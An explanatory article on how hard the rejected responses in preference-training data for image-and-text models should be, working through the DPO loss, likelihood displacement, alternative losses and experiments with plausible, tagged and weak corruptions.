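# Difficulty of rejected responses in preference data for multimodal models

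## What a preference pair is and what makes its rejected response difficult

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, video or sound as input. The most common kind takes an image and a question and answers in text. These models tend to hallucinate, which means they make statements that the image does not support. A common remedy is to train the model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt (an image with a question), a chosen response, which a person or another model has marked as better, and a rejected response, marked as worse. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

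The rejected response matters as much as the chosen one, because training acts on the difference between them. If the two answers differ only in a fact that can be checked against the image, the model has to use the image to tell them apart. But if the rejected answer is also longer, off topic or oddly phrased, the model can learn to avoid those traits without using the image. Dataset builders describe this difference by calling rejected responses "hard" or "easy", but they measure hardness in at least four ways, which often give different results.

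### Why image-and-text models hallucinate

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an image-and-text model as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors. A connecting network converts those vectors into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing at each step the probability of every possible next token, given the image, the question and the answer so far. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then align them on captioned images, and finally fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images.

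The language model learns strong statistical patterns from its text training, and these can outweigh the image. Li and colleagues examined which objects four models from 2023 falsely reported in photos from MSCOCO, a standard collection annotated with 80 types of object. The ten most frequent types accounted for roughly half of the hallucinated objects.

The vision encoder often detects objects correctly even when the full model hallucinates. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took questions on which LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, had hallucinated, and used its vision encoder alone to check whether the object was there. The encoder was right 83% of the time. The paper also compared the model's output probabilities with those of its language model without the image. The two were much closer for hallucinated answers (a divergence of 0.46) than for answers without hallucinations (1.20).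 In one example, the image shows six dwarfs in front of Snow White, and LLaVA-1.5 answers "seven" with or without the image.

Recent models have the same weakness. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, edited ordinary pictures to change the number of some familiar feature, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. Across 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 97.5% on the edited pictures. In 77% of the errors, the model gave the usual count. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised accuracy by only 3.8 points.

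They found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so recognizing the parrot in the image, rather than reading its name in the text, triggers the expected number. This complicates the idea that language simply overrides vision. *FADE* (2026) places the conflict inside the network, where attention modules gather the visual evidence and feed-forward modules in layers 16 to 22 introduce the prior expectation that can override it. In both accounts, the typical hallucination is believable, and a rejected response needs to represent that kind of error if training is to correct it.

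### The tests

Six tests recur in work on preference pairs.

- POPE, from Li and colleagues, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. Half the objects are absent, and the testers pick those at random, from the most frequent objects, or from objects that usually accompany the ones present.
- MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions about images, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer hallucinates. It comes from Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*.
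- AMBER uses 1,004 annotated images for both free descriptions and yes-or-no questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, score it by matching words against the annotations, without a language model as judge.
- Object HalBench counts the absent objects in a model's image descriptions, using MSCOCO annotations and a GPT model to detect them.
- LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions on 24 varied images. GPT-4 rates each answer relative to one from text-only GPT-4, so a score can exceed 100, and it measures general helpfulness more than hallucination.
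- *NaturalBench* (2024) combines two images with two questions whose answers alternate, so that a model giving the same answer for both images must fail. Its strictest score gives credit only when all four answers are right.

### What a pair adds to training on correct answers

Before preference training, developers normally do supervised fine-tuning, in which they give the model prompts with correct answers and raise the probability of each answer, token by token. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the fine-tuning data as a list of inputs with one target each. Preference data has two responses per input.

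In an example adapted from *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025), a photo shows four planes, the question is how many are visible, and the correct answer is "There are four planes visible in the image." Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of that whole sentence, although most of its words can be predicted without the photo. Raising the probability of "four" lowers that of the other numbers, since probabilities sum to one, but fine-tuning doesn't single out "six" as the mistake to avoid. A preference pair singles it out by using "six planes" as the rejected response.

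Supervised data can even teach a model to hallucinate. Sun and colleagues point out that text-only GPT-4 wrote the 150,000 training dialogues for the original LLaVA model from captions and object locations, and that some of the dialogues don't match their images. A model trained on them learns to assert things the image doesn't show. To correct this, they showed crowdworkers two of the model's answers and asked which contained less hallucination. They put the cost of 10,000 such comparisons at $3,000.

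Wadhawan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers alone with preference training on the same 30,000 prompts. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, fine-tuning lowered the LLaVA-Bench score slightly, from 64.8 to 64.0, while preference training raised it to 76.2. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a stronger model from 2025, fine-tuning lowered the NaturalBench score from 32.0 to 23.8, while preference training raised it slightly, to 32.8. The rejected answers probably explain much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it, because the preference method also keeps the model close to its starting point and plain fine-tuning does not.

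### The DPO loss

That preference method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for text models. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. DPO trains on the pairs directly, by minimising this loss:

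$$
L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m)\big], \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (image and question), $c$ is the chosen response and $r$ is the rejected one. $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to a whole response $y$ given the prompt. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

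The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the answers' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues start from the older goal of maximising reward with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. They show that, for the best policy under that goal, an answer's reward equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so this term cancels. The difference between their rewards is therefore $\beta m$, and no separate reward model is necessary.

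The margin $m$ is how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does, in log-probability. Suppose the reference model gives "four planes" a log-probability of −5 and "six planes" −6, and after some training the policy gives them −4.5 and −8.5. The policy's gap is 4 and the reference model's is 1, so the margin is 3. Subtracting the reference model's gap excludes any preference for the chosen response that the model had before training. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.2, a margin of 3 lowers the loss to 0.44.

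The constant $\beta$ sets how far the policy has to move from the reference model to reach a given loss. A margin of 5 lowers the loss to 0.31 when $\beta$ is 0.2, but the same loss takes a margin of 20 when $\beta$ is 0.05. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy near the reference model, while a small one puts more weight on fitting the pairs and increases the risk of overfitting. Each pair's effect on the weights depends on its margin, so the difficulty of the rejected response affects training.

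### Four senses of difficulty

Difficulty is how hard it is to tell the rejected response from the chosen one. That leaves open who is telling them apart, and by what measure. (Some work uses the word for something else again: *S2H-DPO* (2026) grades hardness by the query, and at its lowest level the rejected responses have nothing to do with the image in question.)

A response is difficult for a reader without the image when the reader cannot tell from the text that it is false. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to insert errors into good answers so that a person reading only the altered answer could not recognise it as wrong. Such an answer, like "six planes", is a plausible corruption. At the other extreme, they tried tagged rejected responses, which carry an obvious marker, such as a closing sentence calling the response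 factually incorrect. A tag is a shortcut, a feature that distinguishes the two responses without the image. General knowledge can also be a shortcut. *NaturalBench* gives the example of a test question about a black giraffe, which anyone can answer "no" without looking. General knowledge misleads in the case of the four-eared rabbit, where a reader without the image would believe the false answer, "two ears".

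*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty by subtracting the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response from its log-probability for the chosen one, and counts a pair as easy when the gap is large. It sums log-probabilities over tokens, so response length affects the gap. If a false answer is eight words longer than the true one, and each extra word lowers its log-probability by one, the extra words alone widen the gap by eight. A gap near zero is also ambiguous. Wadhawan and colleagues found a near-zero gap in SIMA, a method that pairs a model's own answers, but a fifth of its pairs were duplicates.

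Similarity in wording is easier to compute. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. Wadhawan and colleagues report an average distance of 6 for their own edited answers and 97 for CSR, a dataset of answers that a model generated and scored itself.

Difficulty in the last sense depends on the gap between the scores an outside judge gives the two responses. The judge may be a person, a large model such as GPT-4V, or CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. Qiu and colleagues use CLIP, and again treat pairs with a large gap as easy.

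The plane photo shows how much these can differ. Suppose the sky is clear and blue, and the chosen response is "There are four planes visible in the image." The table below lists five possible rejected responses. The word counts are exact, while the columns for the model and the judge give expected results.

| Rejected response | Reader without the photo | Reference model's gap | Words edited | Judge marking correctness against the photo |
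|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are six planes visible in the image. | Hard | Probably hard | 1 (hard) | Easy |
| Six planes can be seen in the image. | Hard | Probably hard | 5 (middling) | Easy |
| There are six planes visible in the image, each trailing a long plume of white vapour. | Hard | Easy, through length | 9 (easy) | Easy |
| The sky is clear and blue. | Easy | Probably easy | 8 (easy) | Easy |
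| There are six planes visible in the image. This response is incorrect. | Easy | Probably easy | 5 (middling) | Easy |

The restyled answer and the tagged one differ equally from the chosen response in wording, but a reader without the photo can recognise only the tagged one as the rejected response. The answer with the vapour plumes is as hard for that reader to reject as the plain "six planes", but it would count as easy by the reference model's gap. A competent judge finds every row easy because a wrong count is simply wrong. Judges' gaps become small when answers differ by degree, as when one long description contains a single mistake and another contains two.

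Whether a pair counts as hard can depend on which model scores it. Qiu and colleagues observe that CLIP's gap is wide when the two answers differ in how well they fit the image, while the reference model's log-probability gap is wide when they differ in how well they fit the question. The remark about the sky is true of the photo but does not answer the question, so the pair would tend to be hard by CLIP's gap and easy by the reference model's.

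A low gap or a small edit can also hide a labelling error. If the annotator miscounted and the photo shows six planes, the first row is a mislabelled pair whose rejected response is correct. That response still differs from the chosen one by one word and looks plausible without the photo, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the photo.

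## How the training loss responds to easy and difficult pairs

DPO adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ in small steps that follow the slope, or gradient, of the loss downhill. The gradient determines how much the model learns from each pair. This is why the model may learn little from a rejected response that is too easy, and why one very close to the chosen response can harm the model.

### The weight of a pair

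The gradient follows from the loss by the chain rule. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The reference model stays frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute to the derivative of the margin. Multiplying the two derivatives gives the expression in Rafailov and colleagues:

$$
\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)\big)\Big]
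$$

The difference in the inner brackets sets the direction of the step, which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the pair's weight. It lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the margin grows, so a pair that the policy already separates well has little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight can make a model's output degenerate.

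In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, a study of rejected responses for code and mathematics, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that every margin is zero at the start of training, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. A pair that the reference model already separates by a wide gap gets the same initial weight as a pair with no gap. A pair is easy for DPO if its margin grows quickly once training begins.

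The table gives the weight at several margins, measured in nats (units of natural-log probability). Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

| Margin (nats) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.000000002 |

The top row matters for mislabelled pairs. If the annotator miscounted the planes and the policy learns from other pairs to count correctly, the policy will come to favour the "rejected" answer. The margin will then turn negative and the weight will rise above one half, so DPO will give the mislabelled pair more influence than the correctly labelled ones.

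### How a tag crowds out the visual error

The tagged response from the plane photo is "There are six planes visible in the image. This response is incorrect." No chosen response contains the closing sentence, so the model can make it very improbable without using the photo. Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that this alone brings the margin to 40 nats. The pair's weight is then 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of its original value. That weight applies to every token in the pair, including "six", so the model barely trains against the false count from then on.

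Now suppose the same pair has no tag and a margin of 5 nats. The weight is then 0.38, about 21 times as large as with the tag. To widen this margin, the model has to change the probabilities it assigns to "four" and "six", the part of the answer that depends on the photo.

The model can still learn from the visual error despite the tag, because the weight is near 0.5 in the earliest steps and part of the gradient acts on "six". How much it learns in that time depends on how fast the margin grows, which has to be measured in experiments with actual tags (the subject of the next section).

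Margins of this size do occur. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B, a text-only model, on programming problems with $\beta$ at 0.1. When the rejected answers came from a smaller, 3B model, their log-probability fell by an average of 63 nats during training and that of the chosen answers fell by 10, so the mean margin was 53. When the rejected answers came from the policy's own starting checkpoint, the drops were 16 and 7, and the margin was about 10. The corresponding weights are 0.005 and 0.28. These answers were programs of a few hundred tokens, though, and a ten-word answer about a photo has far fewer tokens over which to accumulate a margin.

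### When the two responses are nearly the same

The closest possible rejected response is not necessarily the best. Its weight would stay near 0.5 for longest, but the weight multiplies the difference between two gradients, which shrinks as the responses become more alike. *TAB-PO* (2026) shows that the two gradients cancel exactly on all tokens before the first token that differs. For example, if the responses are "There are four planes" and "There are six planes", DPO has no direct effect on "There are". Later tokens that match, such as "planes", follow different words, so their gradients cancel only in part.

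What remains can lower the probability of the chosen response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact condition. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step on a single pair, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$
\Delta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\approx k\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-\langle g_c,g_r\rangle\big),\qquad
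\Delta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)\approx k\,\big(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)
$$

where $k$ is the step size times $\beta$ times the pair's weight. The inner product $\langle g_c,g_r\rangle$ is large when the changes that would make one response more probable would do the same for the other. If it exceeds $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, the chosen response loses probability.

For example, let $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ be 4, $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ be 9 and the inner product 5. The log-probability of the chosen response changes by $-k$ and that of the rejected response by $-4k$. Both fall, but the margin grows by $3k$ and the loss decreases. In general, the margin changes by $k\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so someone who watches only the loss or the margin will not notice that both log-probabilities are falling. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often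 has the larger gradient, so both usually fall together.

The concern about small edits began with Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in *Smaug*. They saw the probability of chosen responses drop during DPO on datasets in which the two responses were only a few edits apart. Yuan and colleagues worked through the case of a single differing token, under the same assumption as Pal and colleagues: the words after the difference are more probable following the correct token than following the wrong one. Applied to the plane photo, their result has three parts:

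- "There are" does not change.
- "four" becomes more probable.
- "planes visible in the image" becomes less probable, and the longer this shared ending is, the more the chosen response loses as a whole.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small, an old text model, was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The probability of the chosen answer rose when the answers were single words ("Positive" against "Negative"). It fell when the chosen answer was "Positive sentiment", and fell further when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", which has more words after the label. By the same reasoning, the probability of "The number of planes in the image is four" should be less likely to fall than that of "There are four planes visible in the image", because almost nothing follows the number.

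### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the chosen response's probability. It occurs when the chosen responses are less probable, on average, at the end of training than at the start, even though the loss has decreased. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more probable. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

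In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability to "No" and "Never". Because these experiments trained whole networks, they are a better guide for practice than Yuan and colleagues' analysis, which suggested that one-word answers are safe but assumed that only the model's last layer learns. In the plane example, the danger would be that both "four" and "six" lose probability to "five".

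A larger experiment used DPO to teach models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and for more than 70% of the requests both were refusals. The training instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector that the model computes at each position before it predicts the next token. With $h^c_k$ and $h^r_k$ for these vectors at position $k$ of the chosen and rejected response, the score is

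$$
\text{CHES}(c,r)=\Big\langle \sum_k h^c_k,\ \sum_k h^r_k\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_k h^c_k\Big\rVert^2
$$

The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but uses embeddings in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall. Razin and colleagues trained three text models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. In every model, sets with higher scores produced larger falls. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen responses to the loss.

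They ran the same test with edit distance, and it predicted nothing. The chosen responses gained probability in almost every set, however similar the wording. This seems to contradict Pal and colleagues. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) remarks that several papers blame similar responses for displacement but measure the similarity differently. The type of data probably matters as well. UltraFeedback pairs are separately written answers, so even the closest of them may differ in many places, whereas Pal and colleagues were concerned with pairs a few edits apart. Their warning still applies to a dataset of one-word corrections to image descriptions, but edit distance is a poor guide to the risk for pairs of freely written answers.

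Length also affects the CHES score. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high scores often have a rejected response longer than the chosen one, because nearly all the embeddings point in broadly similar directions, so extra tokens add to the sum. A false answer with an added detail, such as the planes' plumes of vapour, can therefore score high just because it is longer.

### Losses that protect the chosen response

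Several methods keep the pairs and change the loss. DPO implicitly gives a response $y$ the reward $R(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and ordinary DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(R(c)-R(r))$ for a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $r$. The reward is positive when the response is more probable under the model being trained than under the reference model.

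DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen response falls below its starting probability:

$$
L_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(R(c)-R(r)-\lambda\max(0,-R(c))\big)
$$

Suppose the chosen response's log-probability has fallen from −5 to −7 and the rejected one's from −6 to −13. The margin is 5, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. With the penalty constant $\lambda$ set to 5 for illustration, the DPO-Positive loss has instead risen from 0.69 to 0.97, so training discourages this outcome. The developers of the Polish language model Bielik chose DPO-Positive after trying five other methods, and the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as especially suited to pairs with small edit distances.

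Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the penalty does not solve the underlying problem, which is that the rejected response dominates the loss. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Doubling the chosen probability to 0.8 gives a margin of 0.69, while cutting the rejected probability to 0.001 gives a margin of 3.9, even if the chosen probability halves to 0.2. In the second case, the combined probability of the two responses falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the difference goes to responses that are not in the data.

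Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$
L_{\text{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(R(c)-\beta\log\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(r\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}\right)
$$

Here $\lambda$ is the policy's share of the mixture. At the recommended value of 0.5, the fraction cannot fall below one half, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.69 nats to the margin. Any further increase must come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response always keeps at least half its original probability if the dataset has only one pair and the loss falls at every step.

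On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Bounded-DPO raised the text model Qwen2.5-7B's score to 74.3, compared with 72.7 for DPO and 72.5 for DPO-Positive. The 0.5B version scored 27.2, 25.3 and 26.5, respectively. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The bound in Bounded-DPO protects the chosen response, but it cannot make an easy rejected response, such as a tagged one, more informative. The formula implies that once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats, the push against it is less than 1% of what DPO would apply at the same weight. If the tag accounts for those 5 nats, the model gets almost no further training against "six", and the rest of training is close to ordinary fine-tuning on "four planes".

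In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the chosen and rejected descriptions of an image often share correct words, such as the names of objects. They argue that if DPO lowers the probability of those words, the multimodal model falls back on what its language training makes likely and hallucinates more. *LeanPO* (2025) makes a related argument that near-identical video frames are likely to worsen displacement.

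ACPO (Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization) scales down only the rejected term:

$$
L_{\text{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(R(c)-\hat\alpha R(r)\big),\qquad
\hat\alpha=\text{clip}\left(\frac{R(c)-\delta\,(|c|+|r|)}{R(r)},\,0,\,1\right)
$$

The clip function keeps $\hat\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $|c|$ and $|r|$ are the responses' lengths in tokens. The product $\delta(|c|+|r|)$ is a target for the difference in rewards, with $\delta$ set to 0.1. When $R(r)$ is negative, as it usually is, the loss is the same as DPO's until the pair reaches its target. After that, $\hat\alpha$ shrinks and the push against the rejected response weakens. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues kept $\hat\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.95.

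InternVL3-Instruct, an open image-and-text model from 2025, was trained on about 320,000 pairs. On POPE, which tests for object hallucination, the 14B version scored 88.5 before preference training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO, and the 8B version showed the same order. Object hallucination therefore got slightly worse with DPO and slightly better with ACPO. When ACPO used a fixed target instead of one that grows with length, the 14B version scored 88.5.

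The training records fit the displacement explanation only loosely. Under DPO the chosen reward rose, then declined to about +2, while under ACPO it settled near +10. Because +2 is still positive, the chosen responses remained more probable than under the reference model. They had lost part of an earlier gain, which is not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. The formula also sets a higher target for longer answers. For two answers of 10 tokens each, the target is 2, where the DPO weight is 0.12 and the model is still learning from the pair. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the target is 20, where the weight is about two billionths. The easing-off for the longer pair therefore comes after training on it has practically stopped, and only the cap of 0.95 could have an effect before then. The dataset is private, so outsiders cannot check which pairs produced the improvement.

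A simpler remedy is to add a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and reported little decline in the probability of chosen responses, but did not include a comparison run without it. Cho and colleagues warn that the term is hard to tune. At common settings, its effect on the chosen response is at least ten times as strong as DPO's, and it stays constant while DPO's weight on the pair falls, so training on an easy pair soon becomes plain supervised fine-tuning.

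*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. It proves that any loss in this family must meet a certain condition to resist displacement, but not that the condition is sufficient. All these variants warrant caution, because *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

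### What the equations leave open

The theory predicts that models learn poorly from pairs that are very easy or very difficult. A rejected response with an obvious marker soon carries little weight in training, and one that nearly matches the chosen response produces a small gradient that can move the model in the wrong direction. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming experiments where GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and only the source of the rejected ones varied. The table shows the share of held-out problems that the 14B model solved, averaged over four attempts.

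| Rejected answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on the chosen answers only) | 60.9% |
| Gibberish of matching length | 60.9% |
| Wrong programs from a 3B model | 62.6% |
| Wrong programs from the policy's own starting point | 58.2% |

Using gibberish as rejected answers added nothing, although DPO suppressed it more strongly than any real program. Using the policy's own errors, which were often near misses, gave worse results than using no rejected answers at all. Cai and colleagues also drew eight wrong programs per problem from the same source and matched the selected ones for length and share of tests passed. Choosing programs to which the reference model assigned lower probability improved results by 0.5 to 1.3 points over choosing more probable ones.

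These results are from text-only tasks, with difficulty defined by probability under the reference model. They do not show that a plausible false count is too difficult for a model that takes photos as input. Displacement did not explain the results. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 7 to 11 nats with every source of rejected answers, and the size of the drop had almost no correlation with the improvement (0.02). The final margins also did not predict which source would work best.

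Cai and colleagues use an example to show why no general formula can locate the best level of difficulty. The task is to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. If the rejected program returns the smallest number, DPO reinforces the choice of the largest. If the rejected program returns the largest number but never anything below zero, the part it shares with the preferred program cancels, and DPO corrects only the mistake about negative numbers. This second pair is harder and more useful for a model that makes exactly that mistake, while the first is more useful for a model that still confuses largest and smallest. Their mathematical bound on a rejected response's usefulness likewise depends on how far the response moves training towards better performance on the task, a quantity nobody can observe directly.

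## Choosing how plausible the errors should be

The theory doesn't determine how plausible a false answer should be, so dataset builders have to rely on experiments. The main experiments on image-and-text models are by Amirloo and colleagues at Apple, who in July 2024 used DPO to train the open model LLaVA 1.6-7B on several versions of the same preference data. They concluded that the more obvious the errors in the rejected responses, the worse the trained model. However, they published no numbers for their most direct tests, and the comparison they did report numbers for varied other factors besides plausibility.

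### The instructions for writing errors

Amirloo and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce plausible corruptions, which they called "realistic hallucinations". They gave it a question and a good answer, and told it to change the answer into one that "could be correct given the prompt, but is not". GPT-4 could add objects, people or animals, or change their number, position, attributes or spatial relationships. It had to return only the altered answer, which helps keep comments about the error out of the training data.

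The instructions included two worked examples. In the first, the correct answer names a quilting book and its two authors. The false answer gives a different but credible needlework title and changes the authors' first names while keeping their surnames. In the second, the question is what a driver should do next. The correct answer is to keep driving because the light is green and the road ahead is clear. The false answer is to stop because the light on the driver's side is red and cars are crossing ahead. If the false answer had kept the original reasons and changed only the conclusion, a reader could have noticed the contradiction without seeing the road.

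The template contains the question and the answer but not the image, so GPT-4 cannot check that its change is false. The instructions suggest adding things that are missing from the original answer, but these may be present in the image. For example, if the plane photo also shows a bird that the correct answer leaves out, and GPT-4 only adds a bird, the "rejected" response is true and the pair is mislabelled. The paper gives no estimate of how often this happened.

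### The tag and the weaker corrupter

In side experiments, Amirloo and colleagues made the errors easier to spot by having a less skilled language model write them and by adding tags such as "This response is factually incorrect."

Performance dropped in both cases, which they attribute to the corruptions being readily "hackable", meaning that the model can use them as a shortcut. The drop with tags also fits the DPO gradient, which soon gives such pairs almost no weight.

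They published no numbers for either experiment, so the results show only the direction of the effect, not its size. They also did not name the weaker model or say whether the tagged data was worse than no preference training or only worse than realistic corruptions.

The result for the weaker corrupter is also hard to interpret, because a weak model may write less believable errors but may also rewrite too much of the answer or fail to make it false. Later work suggests that the corrupter does not have to be a leading model. Wadhawan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the open model Qwen3-32B to write the errors for 10,000 pairs. The edits became somewhat larger, with an average distance of 10 words instead of 6, but three image-and-text models trained on these pairs still reached 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's errors. However, Qwen3-32B is a capable model from 2025,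 so this does not show how weak a corrupter can be.

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, used much smaller, text-only models that each wrote errors into good answers for their own training. They trained the models with KTO, a relative of DPO that treats answers singly instead of in pairs. This raised the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from an average of 49.1 to 51.8 across seven scores. The same training with rejected answers from UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset, lowered its average to 48.1. This suggests that even a very small model can write errors that are useful, at least for its own training.

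Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tag test with figures, but a text-only study of mathematics comes fairly close. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write wrong solutions that look right. They rewarded it for reaching a wrong answer, following the expected format, and scoring well with automatic judges of the reasoning. They then used its solutions as rejected responses in DPO.

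When Di and colleagues removed the format reward, the writer could produce wrong solutions by leaving out the boxed final answer or breaking the layout. Such a flaw, like a tag, can give the model a shortcut for telling rejected solutions from chosen ones. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.3 on five mathematics tests before DPO, 31.5 after training on solutions written without the format reward, and 34.5 after training on solutions written with the full reward. The comparison is indirect because they do not report how many solutions broke the format.

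There is also evidence that DPO can teach a model to rely on a cue in the prompt. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) used DPO to train the text model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a marker pointing to the correct answer, then tested it on 300 questions where the marker pointed to a wrong answer. The model scored the marked wrong letter highest on 81% of the test questions with $\beta$ at 0.05 and on 62% with $\beta$ at 0.1. This happened even though every chosen answer in the training data was correct.

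### Ranked and corrupted responses at 5,000 pairs

For their comparison, Amirloo and colleagues used VLFeedback, a dataset of about 80,000 prompts drawn from nine sources. Each prompt has four answers, sampled from a pool of 12 models and graded by GPT-4V. In the ordinary version, the chosen and rejected responses are both answers from this pool, selected by rank. In the corrupted version, the rejected response is the chosen one with errors added by GPT-4.

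They limited every version to 5,000 pairs. The table adds two measures to the tests described earlier. MMHal-Bench-V is their variant of MMHal-Bench, in which the judge, GPT-4o, is given the image. MMVet tests knowledge and visual reasoning. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Training data | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MMVet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA 1.6-7B before DPO) | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 86.4 |
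| Ranked rejected responses | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 86.3 |
| Corrupted rejected responses | 3.33 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 85.6 |
| Corrupted, LLaVA prompts only | 2.96 | 86.6 | 41.5 | 87.6 |
| Corrupted, LLaVA prompts, chosen responses from GPT-4V | 3.02 | 86.8 | 40.1 | 86.8 |
| Corrupted, LLaVA prompts, chosen responses from LLaVA 1.5-7B | 3.01 | 88.6 | 42.2 | 87.5 |

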